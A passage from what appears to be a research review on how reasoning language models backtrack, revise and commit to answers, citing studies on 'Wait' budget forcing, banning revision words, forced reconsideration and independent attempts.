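The first backtrack of at least moderate severity typically came about 2,000 words into correct AIME 2024 traces and 3,000 words into wrong ones. In the last twentieth of a trace, about 4 to 5% of lines were backtracks when the answer was right and 21 to 25% when it was wrong. Correct traces averaged about 1.8 bursts of two or more backtracks, and wrong traces averaged 4.7. Wrong traces also had more bursts in every other combination of model and question set, including Phi-4-reasoning and Qwen3.5-9B on science questions.

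The number of bursts adds little information beyond trace length. On AIME 2024, the median wrong trace was 2.6 times as long as the median correct one, and wrong traces had about 2.6 times as many bursts. The difference in timing is more interesting because it accounts for length. But a model usually stops once it settles on an answer, so a correct trace would tend to end with little backtracking even if late backtracking did no harm.

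Bursts also predict failure poorly early in a trace. After 2,000 words, a filter based mainly on backtracking discarded 22% of the AIME 2024 traces but raised accuracy only from 73.2% to 73.5%. At 12,000 words, the filter raised accuracy to 79.4%, but discarding every trace longer than 12,000 words raised it to 80.6%. Late bursts look more like a symptom of failure than a cause. The severity scores came from a model and were not checked against human labels.

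DeepSeek-R1 has a related habit, often called rumination, of re-examining the same idea many times. In one problem, it had to count the ways eight people can sit at a round table if three of them want to sit together. It treated the three as a block and found the right answer, 720. It then fixed one person's seat and got 240, repeated that calculation many cycles later, and eventually got 480. The model had followed a good approach to the right answer but did not settle on it, so this is neither underthinking nor premature commitment.

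Repetition may waste tokens without doing much harm. *TopoBench* (Maniparambil, Hoehing and colleagues, 2026) tested this on two kinds of grid puzzle by giving DeepSeek V3.2, a reasoning model, roughly the first 15% of a correct solution and asking it to finish. Adding two failed detours to the partial solution, each followed by a return to the correct path, had no measurable effect on accuracy. However, two such detours are much milder than twenty rounds of doubt.

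### Early mistakes that persist

A wrong opening lowered accuracy far more. In another version of the same test, Maniparambil and colleagues replaced the correct opening with one that went wrong at the first move but had not yet broken an obvious rule. DeepSeek V3.2's accuracy fell by 20.8 points on Bridges, in which players connect numbered islands, and by 11.3 points on Undead, in which they place monsters in a grid of mirrors.

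This is good evidence that a bad start can cause failure, because the puzzles were otherwise the same. But the researchers supplied the opening, and the model may have been less likely to revise it than one it had written. In traces where the model wrote its own opening, GPT-5-mini labeled 32% of 455 failed attempts as showing premature commitment, meaning that the model kept a provably wrong configuration for at least three steps. Prompts that encouraged planning or showed how to recover from mistakes did not significantly improve results on hard Bridges puzzles.

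Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, found a similar pattern in mathematics. They sampled 64 traces per AIME problem from R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and Qwen3-8B. They treated everything before the first "Alternatively" as the first step and had the model answer from that step alone. For R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, full traces were 40% less accurate on average when this early answer was wrong. The drop was 43% on the hardest group of problems and 33% on the easiest.

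This comparison doesn't show that the first step caused the failure. A first step can run to thousands of tokens and contain a complete solution, so a right answer at that point may just mean that the model has already solved the problem.

The LaBoR benchmark is a better test because it compares accuracy on the same questions with and without a wrong first step. It has 53 questions. The wrong steps came from R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, and neither that model nor its 14-billion-parameter counterpart recovered from them. Most of the eight reasoning models tested scored 3.7 to 11.4 points lower with the wrong step than with the question alone. That loss is much smaller than 40%, even though the steps were selected to be hard to recover from. This may be partly because the questions were also hard, so the models had less accuracy to lose.

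*Committed Before Reasoning* (Jo, 2026) studied a more extreme case with a single question. Someone wants to wash their car at a car wash 100 meters away and asks whether to walk or drive. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. Qwen3-8B recommended walking in 194 of 210 attempts and driving in only 10. Nine of those 10 came with thinking on, but even then the model was wrong at least 85% of the time under every system prompt.

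Jo also used a second language model, trained to answer questions about activations, to read what Qwen3-8B was about to recommend. Just before the recommendation, the second model output "walk" in 10 of the 16 attempts where Qwen3-8B recommended walking and in 5 of the 6 where it recommended driving. On unrelated text, it output "walk" 17% of the time. Jo suggests that walking was the default and that reasoning occasionally overrode it. But the "walk" outputs just before driving recommendations could also mean that the second model was detecting something other than the decision. Jo calls these results preliminary. Qwen3-8B may also have failed because it missed that the car had to be moved, rather than because it settled on an answer early.

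The final example comes from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a vision-language model that isn't a reasoning model but was prompted to write a chain of thought. *The Image Still Has a Say* (Pan, Xu and Shen, 2026) estimated the probability of each multiple-choice option at five points in the chain. In 33.8% of errors, the wrong option had the highest probability by the midpoint and kept it until the end.

Being "in the lead" is a weak standard for commitment. A quarter of the way through, the wrong option averaged 28.5% and the correct one 26.6%, which is hardly a settled choice. About two thirds of the errors did not meet this standard. Pan and colleagues also looked only at wrong answers, so the figure doesn't show whether early leads are more common in wrong answers than in correct ones.

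### When persistence pays

Whether a model should persist depends on its token budget and on whether its approach can work. Suppose an approach takes 2,000 tokens to complete and then succeeds half the time. With a budget of 4,000 tokens, the model can make two full attempts, and the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.5² = 75%. Eight attempts dropped after 500 tokens each use the same budget and never succeed. But if the approach can't work, persisting with it doesn't help.

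Now suppose that half of all approaches are dead ends, and that the model can recognise a dead end after 500 tokens. If it drops only dead ends, its chance of success with B tokens left is

S(B) = ¼ + ¼ S(B − 2,000) + ½ S(B − 500),

with S(B) = 0 when fewer than 2,000 tokens remain. The three terms cover an approach that succeeds, one that could have worked but fails, and a dead end.

| Use of 4,000 tokens | Every approach can work | Half can work | None can work |
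|---|---|---|---|
| Two full attempts | 75% | 44% | 0% |
| Eight attempts, each dropped at 500 tokens | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Full attempts, with dead ends dropped at 500 tokens | 75% | 55% | 0% |

The best strategy in the middle column involves more switching than making two full attempts does. Whether a model switches too often therefore depends on which approaches it drops, so counting its switches isn't enough to tell.

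The example also suggests that underthinking and premature commitment can both result from poor judgement of whether an approach is working. If so, better judgement should reduce both. Peng and colleagues found some support for this when they started models from approaches that DeepSeek-V4-Pro had judged wrong. After training, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B reached the right answer 20.3% of the time, up from 13.2%, and Qwen3-8B 26.6% of the time, up from 23.5%. Both models still failed in most cases, but their success rates should have fallen if the training had taught them to persist with any approach, right or wrong.

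### Keeping answers and dropping approaches

Another possible explanation is that models readily abandon an approach but keep an answer once they have reached one. This would fit the earlier evidence, since Kang and colleagues counted reflections, which rarely changed a candidate answer, and Wang and colleagues counted switches between approaches.

In one experiment, Liao and colleagues took the written solution from the end of a successful trace, removed the sentences that announced the answer, and placed the rest at the start of a new trace. In a second version, they also changed the correct number by 1 or 10 wherever it still appeared. They then added "Alternatively" and let the model continue.

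| Model | Accuracy after correct solution | Accuracy after altered solution |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 94.8% | 28.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 71.4% | 37.0% |

R1-Distill-Qwen-7B behaved as this explanation predicts. It usually failed to recover from the wrong number, even though the next word was a cue to try something else, and it wrote only about 1,100 more tokens. Qwen3-8B fits the explanation less well. It wrote about 8,000 tokens in both conditions. It kept some wrong answers, and it also ended with a wrong answer in 29% of cases where it had started from a correct solution.

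DeepSeek-R1's work on the seating problem is another counterexample, because the model moved away from a correct answer. DeepSeek V3.2's failures on Bridges don't fit the pattern either, because a wrong opening is part of an approach, not an answer.

Models may instead hold on to whatever their later reasoning takes for granted, whether that is an answer, a first step or an assumption about the question. They could then change methods repeatedly without questioning a mistake that all the methods share. In one of Jo's traces, Qwen3-8B considered walking speed, weather and effort. It briefly mentioned where the car might be parked, the one consideration that mattered, but moved on and kept the wrong answer. The trace therefore showed both underthinking and premature commitment.

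This account is plausible but untested. Researchers could test it by recording the approach, the current answer and the main assumptions at each switch, then continuing from the same point with and without the switch. SteadyThought's training data came from a similar procedure, but Peng and colleagues kept only the continuations that succeeded, so we can't tell from those examples whether switching was usually a mistake.

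### Difficulty and model size

Both problems become more common as questions get harder. Wang and colleagues found that models used more thoughts on the harder levels of MATH-500, and the SmartSwitch study by Zhang and colleagues found more thoughts shorter than 100 tokens on harder questions. Maniparambil and colleagues found that DeepSeek V3.2 committed prematurely in 14% of easy attempts and 48% of hard ones at Flow Free, a puzzle about connecting matching dots. Kang and colleagues found the opposite trend, but they looked only at reflection after the first candidate answer.

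Early commitment also does less harm on easy questions, where the answer a large model favors at the start is usually right. On hard questions, the first idea is more often wrong, and a long trace gives the model more chances to abandon a good idea.

The effect of size is less clear. Among the distilled Qwen models that Zhang and colleagues compared, the smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, had more short thoughts than the others. But QwQ-32B had even more, so a model's training can matter more than its size. On LaBoR, a wrong first step did not lower the accuracy of Qwen3-235B-A22B, which suggests that larger models may recover better. But DeepSeek V3.2, with 671 billion parameters, lost more than 20 points after a wrong opening on Bridges.

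Further training doesn't necessarily make a model more resistant to a bad start. Skywork-OR1-32B and Light-R1-32B-DS were both trained from R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, and both scored much higher than that model when given only LaBoR's questions. When Liao and colleagues also gave the models a wrong first step, the two newer models each lost about 9.5 points, compared with 3.7 for the original. They had more right answers to lose, but their ability to recover from someone else's mistake hadn't kept up with their ability to solve problems.

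## What happens when revision is added, removed or replaced

Because models may revise most when an attempt is already failing, some researchers test the effect of revision by changing how much a model revises. They can make the model continue when it would otherwise stop, ban the words that usually begin a revision, or use the same computation for several separate attempts.

### Appending "Wait" when a model tries to stop

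The best-known way of adding revision comes from Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 questions with reasoning traces from Google's Gemini Flash Thinking. The resulting model, s1-32B, ends its reasoning with a special marker. To make it continue, the researchers blocked this marker and inserted "Wait" instead. In one example, the model had counted two r's in "raspberry" and was about to stop. After "Wait", it reread the question, counted again and answered three.

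The model attempted each problem once, so the percentages convert directly into problems solved.

| Benchmark | Problems | Accuracy | Accuracy with budget forcing | Extra problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 50.0% | 56.7% | 2 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 198 | 56.6% | 59.6% | 6 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 92.6% | 93.0% | 2 |

The often-quoted improvement on the AIME is two more problems solved. All three scores rose, but ten more correct answers out of 728 is weak evidence for a general benefit. The AIME gain levelled off once the software had stopped the model from ending its reasoning six times, and Muennighoff and colleagues report that doing this too often can send the model into repetitive loops.

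"Budget forcing" also covers the opposite intervention, in which the software ends the reasoning at a token limit and makes the model answer. When results from both interventions are plotted together, accuracy rises with the length of the trace. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) attributes most and perhaps all of that rise to the limit. A model stopped halfway through a calculation scores badly, so accuracy improves as the limit increases until the model can finish. This doesn't show that reasoning beyond that point helps. Repeatedly appending "Wait" gave inconsistent results, with the accuracy of s1 rising after the fourth "Wait" and falling after the fifth.

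The effect may also depend on the model's training. *Budget Internalization* (2026) tested a version of Qwen3.5-4B trained by reinforcement learning with a fixed budget of about 4,000 tokens. The researchers discarded its final answer, removed the marker that ended its reasoning, appended "Wait" and let it continue. The model used more tokens, but this did not restore the accuracy gains that longer reasoning usually brings.

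### Asking for a second look

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro ran a much larger test on the models they had trained with GRPO. After a first attempt, they queried the model again with the same settings and added "Wait, we need to reconsider. Let's think this through step by step." On MATH-500, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-1.5B rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. Across 320,000 pairs of attempts, the second pass repaired 50,574 wrong answers and spoiled 23,500 right ones.

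Those totals overstate how well the model repaired answers, because about twice as many of its first answers were wrong as right. The last two columns below therefore divide the paper's counts of repaired and spoiled answers by the number of wrong and right first answers, respectively.

| Model and task | First answer right | Second answer right | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
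| Qwen2.5-1.5B, mathematics | 32.2% | 40.6% | 23% | 23% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 55.1% | 61.1% | 34% | 17% |
| Llama 3.1-8B, mathematics | 44.2% | 40.0% | 22% | 37% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, crosswords | 9.7% | 10.2% | 7% | 62% |

Qwen2.5-1.5B changed right answers to wrong ones at the same rate as it corrected wrong ones. Its accuracy rose only because most of its first answers were wrong. If these rates stayed the same at other levels of accuracy, reconsidering would stop helping this model once about 51% of its first answers were right. The equivalent figures in mathematics are 67% for Qwen2.5-7B and 37% for Llama. Llama's first answers were already right more often than that, so reconsidering made it less accurate.

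The study has no neutral second pass for comparison. In a follow-up experiment, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro tried three other wordings, but each also told the model that its reasoning was or might be wrong. Repeating the question should not by itself raise accuracy, since two independent attempts are as likely to go from right to wrong as from wrong to right. But the mathematics prompt limited each response to 750 tokens, so some of the gain may have come from the second pass giving the model room to finish work cut short in the first. A second pass that asked the model only to continue would help separate the effect of doubt from the effect of length.

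The researchers also conclude that reconsidering helps most when the model is uncertain. In a larger set of 464,000 pairs in mathematics, accuracy rose by 15.4 points in the most uncertain fifth of first attempts and by 5.8 points in the rest. But the uncertain attempts also started with much lower accuracy (19.7%, against 35.9%). If the model had corrected 23% of wrong answers and changed 23% of right answers to wrong ones in both groups, the gains would have been about 14 and 7 points, so uncertainty itself may have added little.

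The study's regressions gave conflicting results on whether uncertainty predicts a correct second answer. In the large set, uncertainty had no significant effect once the researchers controlled for the problem and whether the first answer was correct. In the follow-up, with 500 pairs for each wording, greater uncertainty was associated with much higher odds of a correct second answer. The larger analysis gives little reason to use uncertainty to decide when to ask for a second answer.

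### "Wait" after a correct step

Kou and colleagues inserted "Wait," in the middle of a trace, right after a correct step. They chose places where OLMo-3 7B had originally continued without revising, so any revision would be a response to the inserted word. For comparison, they inserted "Next,", "Okay,", "Hold on,", "Hmm," or nothing. Each version of the model continued the same 300 partial traces four times with each insertion.

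The researchers had predicted that reinforcement learning would make the model revise after "Wait," even when nothing was wrong. To avoid relying on a judge, they checked whether the model restated the last quantity with a different value. After zero-RL, the model did this slightly less often after "Wait," than after "Next," (a difference of −1.2 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −4.5 to 2.0).

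This is weak evidence that the word does nothing, because the program used to detect value changes failed a check against another model, Qwen3-32B. Qwen3-32B reviewed 50 of the value changes that the program had flagged and confirmed only five. The program also missed all 19 value changes that Qwen3-32B found among the revisions labelled by the judge. The program could use only 128 of the 300 partial traces, because the others had no suitable equation in the last step. Another table in the paper gives a different figure for the same outcome (−2.3 points).

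The study's main judge, which could not see the inserted word, produced different results. These are the shares of continuations it labelled as revising the correct step.

| Inserted text | Base model | After zero-RL |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.8% | 6.7% |
| "Next," | 5.0% | 5.5% |
| "Hmm," | 8.8% | 13.2% |
| "Hold on," | 13.3% | 21.3% |
| "Wait," | 11.7% | 20.8% |

By these labels, "Wait," prompts revision, and its effect is stronger after zero-RL, but "Hold on," works just as well. "Wait," had a large effect even on the Qwen2.5-32B base model, which never writes the word itself. But the judge recognised only 27% of the revisions that human annotators found in a sample of 40 continuations. With a second judge, the difference between "Wait," and "Next," in the trained OLMo-3 model was about 6 points instead of 15. Kou and colleagues therefore call the test inconclusive.

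The three experiments may seem to conflict, but they asked different questions.

| Experiment | What the researchers added | Where they added it | What came before | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muennighoff and colleagues | "Wait" | Where the model tried to stop reasoning | A complete attempt, right or wrong | Ten more problems solved out of 728 |
| d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro | A sentence telling the model to reconsider | In a second query | A finished attempt, right or wrong | Gains for two Qwen models, a loss for Llama |
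| Kou and colleagues | "Wait," | Between two sentences of a trace | A correct step | Possibly more revision, but no error to repair |

Only the first two experiments could show a gain in accuracy from repairing mistakes. The third could show whether "Wait" triggers a check and whether that check does harm. The check seems to have done little harm. According to the main judge, at most 1.3% of the revisions after "Wait" replaced the correct value with a wrong one. The models in the second experiment spoiled right answers far more often, perhaps because reconsidering a whole solution is more disruptive than checking one step. "Wait" helped little after a single injected error, because most of the reasoning models tested already recovered without it.

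### Banning the words

If revision markers trigger useful checks, banning them should lower accuracy. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*, using a method they call NoWait. They listed 17 common words from QwQ-32B's traces, including "wait", "alternatively", "but", "check" and "maybe". Whenever a model was about to write one, the software lowered the word's score so far that the model almost always chose something else. The table averages their results across three sets of mathematics problems for the first three models and four sets of questions about images for the last two.

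| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy with words banned | Average reduction in length |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 77.1% | 78.3% | 26% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 73.1% | 76.0% | 26% |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.8% | 81.5% | 14% |
| Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking | 56.1% | 52.7% | 49% |
| QvQ-72B-Preview | 59.5% | 57.4% | 24% |

In mathematics, the ban saved many tokens without clearly lowering accuracy. This may be partly because the researchers marked any response longer than 32,768 tokens as wrong, so shortening traces could raise accuracy by helping the model finish within the limit.

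The results were worse for images, where both models became less accurate on all four sets. Kimi-VL's accuracy fell from 34.8% to 27.5% on EMMA-mini, the hardest set. Its responses there were 60% shorter, so the ban may have removed useful work along with the repetition.

The models still needed to reason. A prompt designed to skip the reasoning lowered QwQ-32B's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 73.3% to 46.7%, while banning the words lowered it to 71.3%.

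A lighter penalty shortened responses similarly in a much smaller model. *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) reduced the probability of eight words or phrases, such as "wait", "hmm" and "however", in R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. Responses became about 1,000 tokens shorter, with little loss of accuracy at any of five levels of difficulty. The study also found that inserting one "wait" could make the word about 100 times more likely over the next 20 positions. An unnecessary "wait" can therefore lead to several more, which may explain why suppressing a few words shortens a trace so much.

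Some studies found the words dispensable, but Kou and colleagues cite work by Qian and colleagues (2025) in which suppressing them lowered accuracy. The outcome may depend on the model, the task and the list of words.

A more selective approach removes only the checks that are unlikely to find anything. *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirming Reflections in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) suppressed reflections that merely affirm earlier work, identifying them by a distinctive pattern in the probabilities of their opening words. This shortened the output of R1-Distill-Qwen-7B by nearly a fifth without lowering its accuracy, and the method also worked on QwQ-32B and Qwen3-32B.

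Kou and colleagues had less success with a related method, which blocked "wait" after steps where the model had been confident about its next words. They assumed a check was less necessary there. In tests on four models, the method did not meet the criteria they had set in advance. Confidence may be a poor guide to which checks matter, since a model can be confident of a wrong step.

### Revising without the words

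Banning marker words doesn't necessarily stop a model from revising. In an example from Wang and colleagues, Qwen3-32B solved a competition problem with the words banned and still rejected an invalid solution to its equation, in a noticeably shorter trace. Kou and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Yu, Nakanishi and Cheng that describes the markers as surface cues and finds that suppressing them need not remove reflection. This fits the earlier evidence from Countdown, where Qwen2.5-3B learned to try one combination after another without marking the failures in words.

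The NoWait results therefore show that these models can do without particular words, at least in mathematics, but not that they can do without revision. Stopping Qwen3-8B at its first candidate answer removed all later checking, however it was worded, and lowered accuracy by nearly four points. Banning the words lowered Qwen3-32B's accuracy by less than half a point on average. The models and tests differ, but the contrast would make sense if Qwen3-32B still made the useful checks without the banned words.

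The list also extends well beyond revision words to include "now", "other" and "any", and the software blocked variants of each word. Some of the savings may have come from forcing the model into a plainer style. Researchers could measure how much revision the ban removed by counting how often the model changed an intermediate result or a candidate answer with and without the ban.

### One long search or several short ones

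A model that revises uses its tokens on one long trace. It could instead use them on several independent attempts, which gives it more chances to succeed but requires a way to pick the right answer. A program can do this for a puzzle, while other questions require a vote among the answers or a separate judge.

In *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, Qin and colleagues trained some small models on written searches for Countdown and Sudoku solutions, including the dead ends, and others on correct solutions alone. The second group made several independent attempts at each problem. With equal compute, the independent attempts did better on Countdown, and the models that backtracked did better on Sudoku.

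Qin and colleagues give two reasons why backtracking can perform poorly. A model trained on the traces of a fixed search procedure may copy that procedure even when a better one exists. Having to write out every step can also make a model less likely to do part of the work internally.

The structure of the puzzles probably matters too. A Countdown puzzle with four numbers takes only three operations, so starting again loses little work. A Sudoku solution requires many choices that depend on each other, and starting again throws away all the correct ones.

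To illustrate the difference, suppose each choice is right 90% of the time, and a model that backtracks immediately notices and retracts a wrong one. The table shows the average number of choices needed to reach a solution.

| Choices in a solution | Chance that one attempt succeeds | Independent attempts | Backtracking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 73% | 4.1 | 3.3 |
| 20 | 12% | 164 | 22 |

Backtracking saves less than one choice on average when a problem has three choices, so a poor search strategy could easily cancel the benefit, but the saving is very large when there are 20. The calculation assumes that the model detects every error immediately. This is more realistic in Sudoku, where a wrong number often breaks a rule before the grid is full, than in Countdown, where a wrong operation may not be obvious until the numbers run out.

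Reinforcement learning also changed the comparison, considerably improving the models that had learned to backtrack but producing smaller and more mixed gains in those trained on direct solutions. Backtracking may therefore look worse when a model has only been trained to imitate searches than after reinforcement learning on its own searches. These were small models trained for two puzzles, so the results may not apply to large reasoning models.

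Muennighoff and colleagues also compared long traces with separate attempts, and concluded that sequential reasoning works better. They found that a majority vote among up to 64 answers from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct could not match s1-32B. But Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct had not been fine-tuned on the 1,000 reasoning traces used to train s1-32B, so this comparison can't separate the benefit of longer reasoning from that of the training. A fairer test would compare several votes from s1-32B with one extended trace from the same model, using the same total number of tokens for each.

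In the forced reconsideration experiment, Qwen2.5-1.5B's second answers were right 40.6% of the time, but at least one of its two answers was right in about 48% of cases. Choosing the right answer whenever there was one would have improved accuracy almost twice as much as replacing the first answer with the second did.

### Failed attempts left in the trace

Separate attempts have another advantage, which is that a mistake in one can't affect the next. In a single trace, the model continues to read its failed attempts after it has abandoned them. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (Feng and colleagues, 2025) examined whether this does harm in ten reasoning models, using mathematics and science questions. The researchers represented each trace as a graph and calculated

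failed-step fraction = steps in abandoned branches / all steps.

This fraction predicted correctness better than the length of the trace or the amount of review did. The correlation could arise just because hard problems produce more failed branches, so Feng and colleagues also removed the failed branches from traces, and the models became significantly more accurate. This suggests that failed branches continue to influence a model after it abandons them.

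In Maniparambil and colleagues' puzzle test, failed detours did no such harm, but each was short and ended with a clear return to the correct path. Failed branches in natural traces can be longer, and the model may carry a wrong assumption from one into the next. Written backtracking may work better when the model returns to a sound position than when it only writes that it is starting again.

The software running a reasoning model could remove a failed branch before the model continues, but it is difficult to decide which branches have failed. In the worked example in the first section, the model abandoned a sound method and later used it to check its answer. Software that deleted every abandoned approach would have removed the working needed for that check.
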